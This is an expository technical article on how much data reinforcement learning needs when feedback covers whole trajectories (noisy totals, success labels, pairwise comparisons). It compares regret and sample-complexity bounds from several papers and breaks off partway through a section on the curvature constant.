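# How much data reinforcement learning needs when feedback covers whole trajectories

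## Rewards over whole episodes, and how the data they need is counted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a learner improves by trial and error: it takes actions in an environment, receives a signal of how well it did, and adjusts how it chooses actions. In the textbook version, the signal is a number after every action. People often cannot score every action, but they can judge once, at the end, whether a job got done or which of two attempts was better. The number of attempts the learner needs depends on how coarse the feedback is and on what the judgment behind it can be based on.

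### Episodes, trajectories and policies

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it with a finite set of S states, a finite set of A actions, a horizon H (the number of steps in an episode), transition probabilities and a reward function. At step h, the learner sees the state s_h and picks an action a_h. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s_h, a_h and h. The process is called "Markov" because, given the current state and action, earlier ones don't affect what comes next. After H steps, the episode ends and another begins.

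A trajectory is the full record of one episode, τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_H, a_H). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) distinguishes Markov policies, which use only the current state and the step number, from general policies, which may use everything that has happened in the episode so far. A policy's value is the average reward of the trajectories it produces, and the best policy is the one with the highest value.

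Suppose the reward is additive, so r(τ) = r_1(s_1, a_1) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H). Driving across a city in the least time is an example, since the total time is the sum of the minutes spent on each street. At a junction halfway across, the driver can't change the minutes already spent, so the best choice depends only on the junction and the current time. One can therefore solve the additive case backwards from the last step. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the state it leads to, and some Markov policy is always optimal.

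*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the same delivery in the same state sometimes earns the reward and sometimes does not. Such a history-dependent reward need not split into a sum of per-step terms, and it may depend on the order or combination of events.

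The best policy may then need to use information from earlier steps, as a two-step version shows. At step 1, a colleague asks for coffee with probability 1/2. At step 2, the robot is in the kitchen either way and can bring coffee or stay put. It earns 1 if its action matches what the colleague wanted. The transitions are Markov, but a Markov policy can use only the current state and step, which are the same in both cases, so it is right half the time whatever it chooses. A policy that also uses what happened at step 1 can be right every time.

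The example only works if the environment is random. With no randomness and a fixed start, the best plan is a fixed list of actions, which a Markov policy can follow using only the step number, whatever the reward. Memory can help when two different histories can lead to the same state at the same step.

The best policy may be non-Markov, meaning that it depends on history beyond the current state, even when the score is a sum over steps. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) point this out in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, for tasks whose probability of success is a logistic function of the score, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a learner's score is −2 before the last move. A safe move leaves the score unchanged and succeeds with probability 0.12, while a gamble that adds or subtracts 2 with equal odds succeeds with probability 0.26, so the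 gamble is better. If the score is +2 instead, the safe move succeeds with probability 0.88 and the gamble with probability 0.74, so the safe move is better. The state and the available moves are the same in both cases, but the best move depends on the score from earlier steps.

One remedy is to add the missing memory to the state. A reward machine is a small finite-state device that runs alongside the environment and tracks relevant events, such as "coffee requested, not yet served". *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as providing just enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so that standard algorithms apply. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that one machine state suffices for any Markov reward, but a finite machine cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits to a state. Within a fixed horizon H, every count is finite,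 so a suitable machine always exists. In the worst case, however, it must store the whole history, and the number of machine states grows exponentially with H. The remedy is therefore practical only when the reward depends on a few events that are already known.

### What the learner observes

With per-step feedback, the learner sees a reward after every action. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, explain why this feedback is often hard to collect. A person asked to score every moment of a car's driving may refuse or take too long. A user interrupted by a question at every screen of an interface may grow impatient and rate everything lower, which makes the ratings less accurate.

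Efroni and colleagues therefore let the learner see only the states and actions along the trajectory and a noisy total reward, which is the sum of the random per-step rewards. The learner generally cannot recover the per-step rewards from this total.

A success-or-failure label is coarser still. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes, where it is hard to score each movement of the arm but easy to see at the end whether the clothes are folded. In their model, the label is 1 with probability σ(w·φ(τ)), where φ(τ) is a list of known features of the trajectory and w is an unknown list of weights. The function σ, which turns the score w·φ(τ) into a probability, is called the link function. Where it is nearly flat, labels are almost certain, so each one gives little information about the score. Bounds account for this effect through the curvature constant,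 which is the inverse of the link function's smallest slope.

The last kind of feedback is a comparison. Someone looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. Wang and colleagues model this person as an oracle that prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)), and they require both trajectories to come from actual play, since a person may be unable to judge an artificial one. When σ is the logistic function the result is the Bradley–Terry model, which one can also write as

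P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = exp(r(τ₁)) / (exp(r(τ₁)) + exp(r(τ₂))).

Two trajectories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring trajectory a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Chen and colleagues present the same formula, with a prompt and two candidate answers in place of the two trajectories, as the common model of human preferences in language model fine-tuning.

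### Why comparisons leave a constant open

Adding 5 to the score of every trajectory leaves the differences between scores unchanged. The comparison probabilities therefore stay the same, and no amount of data can reveal the change. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that nothing else about the scores is lost. The logistic function is one-to-one, so the probability of a verdict determines the difference in scores exactly. The differences from one reference trajectory then give the score of every other trajectory up to a single additive constant.

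The constant does not affect which policy is best, because it raises the value of every policy equally. However, it can mislead algorithms that use a common method of exploration, which favours reward estimates under which the best policy looks most valuable. An estimate can look more valuable just because its constant is larger. In the language-model setting, Chen and colleagues remove this effect by subtracting the average score of a fixed reference policy. They also note that when people only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own free constant. Similarly, if people only compare trajectories with the same starting state, each starting state has its own free constant. This does not affect which policy is best either, since the policy does not choose where it starts.

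The argument holds only for episodes of fixed length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives tasks that end on success or failure as an exception. A robot that receives −1 for each step in a maze should leave quickly, but if 2 is added to each step's reward, it should stay as long as it can. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot distinguish the two rewards.

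Noise in the verdicts helps the learner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that Bradley–Terry noise reveals how much better one trajectory is than another, whereas error-free verdicts reveal only which is better. Order alone is not enough in a random environment, where a learner must constantly choose between uncertain outcomes. For example, knowing that A beats B and B beats C does not settle whether a certain B is preferable to an even chance of A or C.

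### Regret, samples and queries

Three quantities measure how much data a learner needs. Regret is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the learner played, summed over K episodes. If the best policy succeeds 90% of the time and the learner spends 100 episodes on policies that succeed 60% of the time, its regret is 30. Sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner needs to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Query complexity, which Wang and colleagues count separately, is the number of times the learner queries a human evaluator.

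With one label per episode, the number of samples equals the number of queries. With comparisons, either number can be larger. A learner may ask several people about the same pair of trajectories, or it may play an episode whose quality it can already predict and ask nobody. If episodes run in a simulator and paid experts give the feedback, the queries are the expensive part. Neither count measures computing time, and some algorithms with good bounds require calculations that nobody knows how to do efficiently.

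A bound on regret yields a bound on samples by a short argument, which Chen and colleagues work through. Suppose that an algorithm's expected regret after K episodes is at most C√K, where C gathers everything that does not depend on K. Pick one of the K policies it played, uniformly at random. The expected shortfall of that policy is the average regret per episode, which is at most C√K / K = C/√K. To push this down to ε, take

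K = C²/ε² episodes.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, this requires 10,000 episodes, and halving ε quadruples that number. This bounds only the average shortfall over the random pick. By Markov's inequality, the shortfall is at most C/(δ√K) with probability at least 1 − δ, so keeping it within ε with that probability requires 1/δ² times as many episodes.

In the reverse direction, no general method turns a sample bound into a regret bound of matching quality, as Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) note in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*. This is because an algorithm may perform very badly while it gathers information and only then output a good policy. If it explores for C²/ε² episodes and follows that policy for the rest of the K episodes, with returns between 0 and 1, its regret can reach about C²/ε² + εK. The best choice of ε leaves a total of order K^(2/3), which is larger than √K.

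All of this assumes that the learner decides what to try. A learner that works from a stored set of episodes cannot choose, and the number of samples it needs also depends on coverage, meaning how often the data include what a good policy would visit.

### Changing the scale of the reward

An error of 0.1 is more significant when returns lie between 0 and 1 than when they lie between 0 and 100, and papers use different ranges. Efroni and colleagues put each per-step reward in [0, 1], so the total over an episode of H steps lies in [0, H]. Wang and colleagues put the score of a whole trajectory in [0, H]. Chatterji and colleagues define a policy's value as its probability of success, which lies in [0, 1] at any horizon.

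Dividing returns in [0, H] by H puts them in [0, 1], and a policy within ε of the best on the old scale is within ε/H of the best on the new one. So a sample bound for returns in [0, 1] applies to returns in [0, H] after replacing ε with ε/H. A bound of C²/ε² becomes C²H²/ε², which at H = 10 increases the stated number of episodes a hundredfold, though the problem is no harder. A regret bound gains a factor of H. For this reason, *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) follows earlier work in restricting the total reward to [0, 1] before comparing the difficulty of long and short episodes.

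The rule helps reconcile two results that differ by a factor of H³. For ordinary per-step feedback, Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee whose main term is SA/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, with total reward at most 1. Chen and colleagues use SAH³/ε² as their example, with each step's reward in [0, 1]. Rescaling accounts for a factor of H². The remaining factor of H arises because Chen and colleagues let the transition probabilities change from step to step. According to Zhang and colleagues, this multiplies regret by √H, and hence the number of samples by H.

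Requiring a total reward of at most 1 is a weaker condition than requiring at most 1/H at every step, because it allows a single step to carry the whole reward. A bound proved under the stricter condition therefore does not carry over unchanged. When feedback passes through a link function, rescaling the scores without rescaling the link also changes the behaviour of the person giving the verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, the best trajectory beats the worst at most 73% of the time if scores lie in [0, 1], but can win more than 99.99% of the time if they lie in [0, 10]. The rule therefore holds only if the link is rescaled too, which also changes the curvature constant.

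### The two-action chain

A toy problem illustrates the effect of the reward class. An episode has H = 10 steps. Each step has one state and two actions, 0 and 1, and the learner moves on to the next step whichever it picks. A trajectory is thus a string of ten zeros and ones, and there are 2^10 = 1,024 of them. The learner has nothing to learn about the environment except the reward.

If each step contributes separately, the reward is a base value plus a fixed bonus for choosing action 1 at each of the ten steps, which gives 11 free parameters. (A table with one entry for each action at each step would have 20 entries, but only 11 independent parameters, because adding a constant to both of one step's entries and subtracting it from both of another's leaves every total unchanged.) If pairs of steps can also interact, for example if picking something up at step 3 is rewarded only when the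 learner delivers it at step 7, each of the 45 pairs has its own bonus or penalty, and the count rises to 56. If the reward can depend on the actions in any way, the count is 1,024, because each trajectory has its own score.

| What the reward may depend on | Free parameters | H = 10 | H = 20 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 1 + H | 11 | 21 | 51 |
| Steps and pairs of steps | 1 + H + H(H − 1)/2 | 56 | 211 | 1,276 |
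| Anything in the trajectory | 2^H | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about 10^15 |

Comparisons leave one constant undetermined, so for them each entry falls by one.

These figures count parameters, but the amount of data needed can be far higher or lower than the parameter count suggests. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a problem similar to the chain. One action at each step earns (1 + Δ)/2 and the other earns (1 − Δ)/2, but the learner sees only a label of 0 or H whose average equals the return. With H = 10 and Δ = 0.1, one wrong action changes the probability of the high label by only one percentage point. Detecting that change takes on the order of 10,000 labels, though the reward has only 11 parameters. In contrast, if the learner knows in advance that the true reward is one of two very different tables of 1,024 scores, it can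 identify the right table from a few well-chosen episodes. Theorists therefore often replace the parameter count with covering numbers, which measure how many functions are needed to approximate the whole class, and the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep encountering inputs whose values it could not have predicted from earlier ones.

### Two costs that tend to arrive together

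The chain also shows two separate reasons why feedback on whole episodes might need more data. The first is that each episode provides fewer labels. If the reward is additive and there is no noise, a learner with per-step feedback can learn everything from two episodes, one with action 0 throughout and one with action 1 throughout. With only the total at the end, it needs 11 episodes, one for each unknown, even though the reward is the same. The second reason is that the class of possible rewards may be wider. If the learner still receives one number per episode, determining every score takes 56 episodes when pairs of steps may interact and 1,024 when the reward can be any function of the action sequence.

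Papers often change both when the reward is observed and whether it is Markov. Efroni and colleagues change only when it is observed, since their reward is still a sum over steps. Chatterji and colleagues change both, and they attribute the extra factors in their regret bound to rewards that are non-Markov and arrive only at the end of the episode. This bound does not show how much of the extra regret comes from each change, and because it is an upper bound, it does not show that the extra regret is unavoidable.

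## One noisy total per episode, when the reward is a sum over steps

When the reward is a sum over steps and the learner sees only a noisy total for each episode, any extra data it needs is due to the missing per-step labels. Efroni and colleagues gave the first regret bounds for this problem. Later work has determined how much extra data the learner needs in one version of the problem, up to logarithmic factors.

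### Recovering step rewards from totals

Let d(s, a) be the number of times a trajectory takes action a in state s, and let r(s, a) be the average reward for doing so. Then

total = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a) + noise,

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The learner sees the trajectory, so it knows the counts, and only the rewards are unknown. Each episode therefore gives one linear equation in SA unknowns. If rewards may differ from step to step, as in the two-action chain, the learner counts visits separately for each step and there are HSA unknowns. Least squares picks the table of rewards whose predicted totals have the smallest sum of squared errors.

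In a three-step version of the chain, for example, the unknowns are the base value (the total when every action is 0) and the bonuses b₁, b₂ and b₃ for choosing action 1 at steps 1, 2 and 3. For now, we assume there is no noise.

| Episode | Actions | Total | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | base = 1.0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | base + b₁ + b₂ = 1.5 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1.7 | base + b₁ + b₃ = 1.7 |
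| 4 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.4 | base + b₂ + b₃ = 1.4 |

After three episodes, the learner knows that b₃ is 0.2 larger than b₂, but not how large b₁ is. If b₁ is 0.1, the best plan is to choose action 1 throughout, for a total of 2.1. If b₁ is 0.6, then b₂ is negative and the best plan is the one from episode 3. The fourth episode leaves only one solution, b₁ = 0.4, b₂ = 0.1 and b₃ = 0.3. The best plan is then to choose action 1 throughout, for a total of 1.8, although the learner has never tried it.

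Noise makes totals less informative than per-step labels even when there are enough equations. In these four episodes, the least-squares estimate of b₁ is the average total of episodes 2 and 3 minus the average total of episodes 1 and 4. If each step adds independent noise with variance v, each total has variance 3v, and so does the estimate. A learner with per-step labels compares only the rewards from step 1, so its estimate has variance v. The learner with totals therefore needs three times as many episodes to estimate b₁ equally well. In a chain of H steps with a similarly balanced set of episodes, it needs H times as many.

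### A bonus that is not a sum over steps

In a random environment, the learner doesn't control which states it reaches, so it can't choose a balanced set of episodes. It also tries to earn reward while it learns. A common solution is to give each policy a bonus for uncertainty and play the policy with the highest estimated value plus bonus. With per-step feedback, each state-action pair can have its own bonus, which shrinks as the learner visits the pair more often. A policy's bonus is then a sum over steps, like its reward, and the learner can find the policy with the highest total by working backwards from the last step.

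With totals, the natural bonus has a different form. Write r̂ for the least-squares estimate and d for the vector of visit counts in one episode. Let A = λI + Σ d dᵀ, where the sum runs over past episodes and λ is a small regularising constant. Efroni and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true reward lies in an ellipsoid around r̂ whose shape depends on A. If d_π is the vector of average visit counts under policy π, the policy's value is d_π · r, and its value plus bonus is

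d_π · r̂ + ℓ √(d_πᵀ A⁻¹ d_π),

where ℓ is of order √(SAH) up to logarithmic factors. When the learner knows the transition probabilities, choosing the policy that maximises this expression guarantees regret of order SAH√K, with each step's reward in [0, 1].

The difficulty is computing that policy. Suppose the learner has played 000 and 110 thousands of times in the three-step chain, and nothing else. It knows the base value and b₁ + b₂ accurately, but it can't separate b₁ from b₂. The bonus should therefore be close to zero for 000 and 110, and large for 100 and 010. No sum over steps can behave like this. For any such sum f,

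f(000) + f(110) = f(100) + f(010),

because both sides contain the same terms. Whether action 1 at step 2 deserves a bonus depends on the action at step 1, so the learner can't plan backwards from the last step. What remains is to maximise a convex function over all policies, which is NP-hard in general, and there are A^(SH) deterministic policies to search.

### How random perturbation restores planning

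Efroni and colleagues avoid this search with Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a random guess about the reward. Before each episode, the learner adds Gaussian noise to r̂, with a covariance proportional to A⁻¹, and plans as if the result were the true reward. The noise is large in the directions that past episodes leave uncertain. In the example above, it shifts b₁ and b₂ by large and nearly opposite amounts. One draw might add 0.5 to b₁ and subtract 0.5 from b₂, which leaves the value of 110 unchanged but raises the value of 100 by 0.5. Another draw might favour 010. Playing either trajectory helps the learner estimate b₁ and b₂ separately.

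The perturbed reward is still a table with one number for each state and action, so the learner can plan backwards from the last step as usual. The random draw now accounts for the correlations that kept the bonus from being written as a sum over steps.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner estimates them from observed frequencies and adds an ordinary bonus of about H/√n to each state-action pair it has visited n times. This bonus is a sum over steps, so it does not complicate planning. The reward regression uses actual visits rather than predicted average visits, so errors in the estimated transitions do not distort it. When SA ≥ H and the transitions and rewards do not change from step to step, the full algorithm has a regret guarantee of order S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K.

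Efroni and colleagues give H√(SAK) as the best possible rate with per-step feedback. Their guarantee for totals is larger by a factor of S^(3/2)A√H, but much of this gap may come from their method. They attribute a factor of √(SA) to Thompson sampling, which they used to make planning feasible, and a factor of √S to how they handle unknown transitions. They don't prove a lower bound showing that either factor is necessary when the learner sees only totals.

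A single random draw also complicates the proof, because it overestimates the best policy's value only with some constant probability. In *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024) instead make about log(K/δ) independent draws, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. They plan for each draw and follow the plan with the highest predicted value. If each draw had a one in four chance of overestimating the best policy's value, 20 draws would all fail to do so only 0.3% of the time.

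Cassel and colleagues use this method in linear Markov decision processes, where each state-action pair has a known list of d features and both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. The regret guarantee of √(d⁵H⁷K) does not depend on the number of states, which can therefore be very large. Planning is harder here because estimated transition probabilities can be negative or add up to more than 1, so predicted values can grow exponentially with H. Algorithms for per-step feedback prevent this by limiting every value to the range [0, H]. But with perturbed rewards, this limit would bias the noise and break the correlations between steps that make the noise useful. Cassel and colleagues therefore limit values to a wider range, symmetric around zero.

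### Losses that change from one episode to the next

So far, the average reward of each action has stayed fixed. In *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) let an adversary choose a new table of per-step losses for every episode, with the whole sequence fixed in advance. Each loss lies in [0, 1], and regret is measured against the single best policy in hindsight over all K episodes. Least squares no longer works as before because there is no fixed table to recover.

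A policy's expected loss is still linear in its occupancy measure, which lists the probability of each state, action and next state at each step. If the learner knows the transitions, choosing a policy is therefore a linear bandit problem, in which each option is a vector and its loss is linear in that vector. If the learner doesn't know them, the policy it plays has a different occupancy measure from the one it chose. Cohen and colleagues call this problem a distorted linear bandit. Their algorithm re-estimates the transitions whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair at some step doubles. It also raises its learning rate to offset the bias that the distortion causes in its loss estimates. They state their regret bound as √K times an unspecified polynomial in H, S and A. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki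 and Mansour, 2025) gives the full expression as H⁵S⁶A^(5/2)√K.

Lancewicki and Mansour reduce these exponents with a simpler way of assigning credit. Standard methods estimate the Q-value, which is the expected loss from the current step onwards after each action. A learner that sees only totals can't compute this directly, because the total also includes losses from earlier steps. Lancewicki and Mansour instead use the expected loss of the whole episode given that the learner takes action a in state s at step h, which they call the U-value.

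Suppose episodes that reach a state have already lost 3 on average, and two actions there lead to further losses of 2 and 4. Their Q-values are 2 and 4, and their U-values, which include the earlier loss, are 5 and 7. The difference between the actions is the same either way because the loss is additive and the policy is Markov. If the reward depended on history, the better action could depend on what happened before the learner reached the state, and averaging over those histories could hide this.

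The learner estimates the U-value of a state and action at a given step from an episode's total loss. If the episode included that state and action at that step, the estimate is the total loss divided by the probability of such a visit. Otherwise, the estimate is zero. The learner adds a small constant to the denominator so that rare visits do not produce enormous estimates. It then shifts probability away from actions with high estimated losses, with a bonus to encourage exploration. It never estimates the loss of an individual step.

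The method is a form of policy optimisation, which adjusts a policy directly. Efroni and colleagues had noted that a basic method of this kind needs only each episode's total, but may need exponentially many episodes when exploration is hard. They conjectured that an exploration bonus would help. Lancewicki and Mansour add such a bonus and guarantee regret of order H³S√(AK) when the transitions are unknown. This improves on the earlier guarantees for fixed reward distributions, even though it allows an adversary to choose the losses.

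The next table compares the main terms of these bounds for per-step rewards or losses in [0, 1] and transitions that may differ between steps. Lancewicki and Mansour adapt the bound of Efroni and colleagues to such transitions by treating each state at each step as a separate state, which changes H^(3/2) to H^(7/2). The last column gives the factor multiplying √K when H = 10, S = 100 and A = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms.

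| Result | Transitions | Rewards or losses | Regret | Multiple of √K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, adjusted | Unknown | Fixed distribution | √(H⁷S⁴A³K) | 2.5 × 10⁸ |
| Cassel and colleagues, tabular case | Unknown | Fixed distribution | √(H⁷S⁴A³K) | 2.5 × 10⁸ |
| Cohen and colleagues | Unknown | Adversarial | √(H¹⁰S¹²A⁵K) | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Lancewicki and Mansour | Unknown | Adversarial | √(H⁶S²AK) | 200,000 |
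| Lancewicki and Mansour | Known | Adversarial | √(H⁴SAK) | 2,000 |
| Best guarantee with per-step feedback | Unknown | Adversarial | √(H⁴S²AK) | 20,000 |
| Best possible with per-step feedback | Known | Adversarial | √(H²SAK) | 200 |

Regret over K episodes cannot exceed HK, which is 10K here. A bound of 2.5 × 10⁸ √K is lower than that only after about 6 × 10¹⁴ episodes, so the early results mainly show that regret grows as √K with polynomial factors. They give little indication of how many episodes a learner would need in practice.

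### The part of the cost that is unavoidable

When the learner knows the transitions, Lancewicki and Mansour also prove a lower bound of order H²√(SAK). It matches their guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, when SA is at least H². (For smaller SA, the guarantee has a larger term of order H³√K.)

The proof starts from a problem much like the two-action chain, with one state, A actions at each step and only the total loss visible at the end. Earlier work shows that any learner facing this problem, known as the multi-task bandit, must have regret of order H²√(AK) in the worst case. Lancewicki and Mansour place a separate copy of the problem in each of S states. The first step of an episode sends the learner to one of these states at random, where it stays until the episode ends. The learner gets no information about the other states while it is there. Each state receives about K/S episodes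 and so contributes regret of order H²√(AK/S). Summing over all S states gives total regret of order H²√(SAK).

A rough calculation explains the factor H². With per-step feedback, the one-state problem splits into H separate bandit problems, each with regret of order √(AK), for a total of H√(AK). If the learner sees only the total loss, the losses at all the other steps act as noise when it judges one action. If the adversary makes the losses at different steps rise and fall together, the total loss can vary by order H between episodes. This makes the regret in each of the H problems about H times as large, so the overall regret is about H²√(AK).

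Lancewicki and Mansour report that with per-step feedback and known transitions, the best possible regret is of order H√(SAK), including for adversarial losses. Seeing only the total therefore multiplies regret by H, and the lower bound proves that no algorithm can avoid this. Reaching a given average regret per episode takes H² times as many episodes, or 100 times as many when H = 10. With totals in [0, H], the average regret falls to ε after about H⁴SA/ε² episodes. The sharp rate for recorded data is also of order H⁴/ε².

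The penalty for observing only totals may be smaller when noise is independent across steps, as Efroni and colleagues assume. The noise in the total is only of order √H, and the same rough calculation gives H^(3/2)√(AK) for the one-state problem. This is consistent with the balanced example above, where totals required H times as many episodes rather than H² times. The lower bound for adversarial losses does not determine how large the penalty is in this case.

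When transitions are unknown, the same lower bound applies, but Lancewicki and Mansour's guarantee is larger by a factor of H√S, so the exact data requirement is still unknown. Even with per-step feedback, the best guarantee they report for adversarial losses does not match the known lower bounds. That guarantee is smaller than their guarantee for total feedback by a factor of H, but comparing the two doesn't show how much of the difference is unavoidable.

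### When there are too many states for a table

All the tabular guarantees grow with the number of states, so they are of no use when a state is, for example, a camera image. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, replace this number with coverability, which measures how widely different policies can spread over states and actions. Let d_h^π(s, a) be the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. Coverability is

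C_cov = min over μ₁, …, μ_H of max over h, π, s, a of d_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a),

where each μ_h is a probability distribution over states and actions. A small value means that, at each step, a single distribution gives reasonable weight to everything any policy is likely to visit. The learner does not need to know this distribution.

In the two-action chain, μ_h can put probability 1/2 on each action. No policy takes an action with probability above 1, so C_cov is 2 for any horizon, even though there are 2^H trajectories. With S states and A actions, C_cov is at most SA, because μ_h can be uniform. C_cov can also be small when there are infinitely many states.

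The learner starts with a class of candidate reward functions R and a class of candidate value functions f, where f_h(s, a) is the predicted reward from step h onwards if the learner acts as well as possible after taking action a. In each round, it chooses f and R together to maximise

λ f₁(s₁) − L_value(f, R) − L_reward(R).

The term f₁(s₁) is the predicted value of the best policy from the starting state, and λ controls how strongly the learner favours optimistic predictions. L_reward is the sum of squared differences between the observed totals and the totals that R predicts. L_value measures how far f is from being consistent with R. At each step of each past episode, it compares f_h(s_h, a_h) with R_h(s_h, a_h) plus the highest value of f at the next state, and squares the difference. Random transitions make some of these differences large even when f is correct, so the algorithm subtracts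 the smallest loss that any function from a third class, of helper functions, could achieve in place of f_h.

The fit doesn't require observed rewards for individual steps. It uses the candidate R to fill in the missing per-step rewards, and the observed totals limit which candidates are plausible. The two parts have to be fitted together, because a learner that fits the reward first and plans afterwards can get stuck where it gathers no useful data.

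After each fit, the learner plays H episodes. In episode h, it follows the best policy according to f for the first h steps, then switches to a fixed reference policy. Consecutive episodes use the same policy at every step except one, which helps the learner work out where in the trajectory the reward came from. At the end, it returns a policy chosen at random from its rounds.

For this algorithm, Chen, Jia and colleagues guarantee a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes of order

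C_cov · d · H³ / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The total reward lies in [0, 1], and d is the logarithm of the covering number of the function classes, which is roughly the number of parameters. The guarantee requires the classes to contain the true reward and value functions. It also requires completeness, meaning that for any candidate f and R, the helper class contains the function obtained by adding R at one step to the expected best value of f at the next. If these conditions hold only approximately, the error in the final policy grows in proportion to the violation.

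This is about H times as many episodes as in the guarantee for GOLF, a comparable algorithm that uses per-step rewards. The number of rounds is of the same order in both bounds, so the extra factor of H comes from playing H episodes in each round. Chen, Jia and colleagues do not prove that this factor is necessary. However, they prove that for some problems with simple reward functions, learning from outcomes takes exponentially many episodes while learning from per-step rewards does not. A small reward class alone is therefore not enough for a guarantee of this kind.

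In the tabular case, C_cov and d are both at most about SA, so the bound becomes S²A²H³/ε². Rescaling Lancewicki and Mansour's guarantee to totals in [0, 1] gives a main term of H⁴S²A/ε². The general method's bound is therefore smaller by a factor of H but larger by a factor of A. It also allows a single step to carry the whole reward, while the rescaled guarantee requires each step's reward to be at most 1/H.

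If transitions are deterministic, the algorithm becomes much simpler. The reward at a step is then exactly the value of taking the chosen action in the current state minus the value of the next state, so any candidate f already implies a reward for the whole trajectory:

Σ [f_h(s_h, a_h) − max over a of f_{h+1}(s_{h+1}, a)].

The learner can fit this sum directly to the observed totals. It no longer needs a separate reward class, the helper class or the completeness condition, and it plays only one episode per round. The proved bound has H⁴ in place of H³ and uses a slightly larger version of coverability when the starting state is random.

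A version for comparisons works in nearly the same way. The learner compares each exploratory trajectory with one from the reference policy, and replaces the squared error in L_reward with the logistic loss for the comparison's outcome. It also subtracts the reference policy's estimated value from the optimistic term, which cancels the additive constant that comparisons can't determine. The guarantee is again of order C_cov · d · H³/ε², up to constants that depend on β, which multiplies reward differences in the Bradley–Terry model. These constants can matter a great deal, because each comparison reveals little when β is small. With total rewards in [0, 1] and β = 0.1, the best possible trajectory beats the worst only 52.5% of the time.

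## One success-or-failure label per episode, with a linear score for the whole trajectory

When the reward is a sum over steps, the learner can use episode totals to work out the per-step rewards. Chatterji and colleagues instead let an episode's score depend on how events at different steps combine, and the learner sees only whether the episode succeeded. They prove that regret still grows as √N, where N is the number of episodes. However, the algorithm with this guarantee may need exponential computation, and their efficient version again assumes that the score is a sum over steps.

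### Features of a whole trajectory

The label is 1 with probability σ(w·φ(τ)), where σ is the logistic function, φ(τ) lists d known features of the trajectory τ, and w lists their unknown weights. The transition probabilities are unknown and do not change from step to step. Returns are success probabilities, so they lie in [0, 1].

The score is linear in the features, but it doesn't have to be a sum over steps. In the two-action chain, for example, a feature can indicate whether the learner picks action 1 at both step 3 and step 7. The number of features, d, equals the earlier parameter count for the chain, which is 56 when pairs of steps can interact and 1,024 when each trajectory has its own feature. The learner doesn't discover features, so the guarantee requires the right ones from the start.

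Chatterji and colleagues also assume that φ(τ) has length at most 1 and that w has length at most a known number B, so scores lie between −B and B. Suppose each of the ten steps in the chain adds or subtracts 0.5. Ten features of ±1/√10, each with a weight of 0.5 × √10, give this score, and the weight vector has length 5. With 20 such steps, B would have to be at least 10. So B can grow with the horizon even when each step's effect on the score stays the same.

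### Why an additive score still calls for memory

Suppose the features are sums over steps, and the learner has a score of c so far. To succeed as often as possible, it must maximise the average of σ(c + the rest of the score). If σ were a straight line, c would add the same amount to every option and the learner could ignore it. But σ curves upwards below zero and downwards above zero, so risk helps a learner that is behind and hurts one that is ahead. The gamble in the earlier example was therefore the better move at a score of −2 but not at +2.

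With additive features, the learner needs to remember only c, the current state and the current step. Other features may require it to remember more, such as whether it chose action 1 at step 3.

Changing the goal avoids the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) also use logistic labels, but look for the policy with the highest expected score. Their score is a sum over steps, so some Markov policy is optimal. However, the policy with the highest expected score may not have the highest probability of success. For example, at a score of −2, a gamble that adds 2 or subtracts 2.5 with equal probability lowers the expected score by 0.25 but raises the probability of success from 12% to 26%.

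### The curvature constant

In this model, the curvature constant is

κ = max of 1/σ′(w·φ(τ)),

where the maximum runs over all trajectories and all weights of length at most B. The inverse slope of σ at z is e^z + e^(−z) + 2. If some trajectory has features of length 1, then κ = e^B + e^(−B) + 2. Chatterji and colleagues give the simpler bound κ ≤ exp(B), which is correct up to a factor of 4.

| B | Highest possible success probability | κ | √κ |
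|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 12 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 148 |

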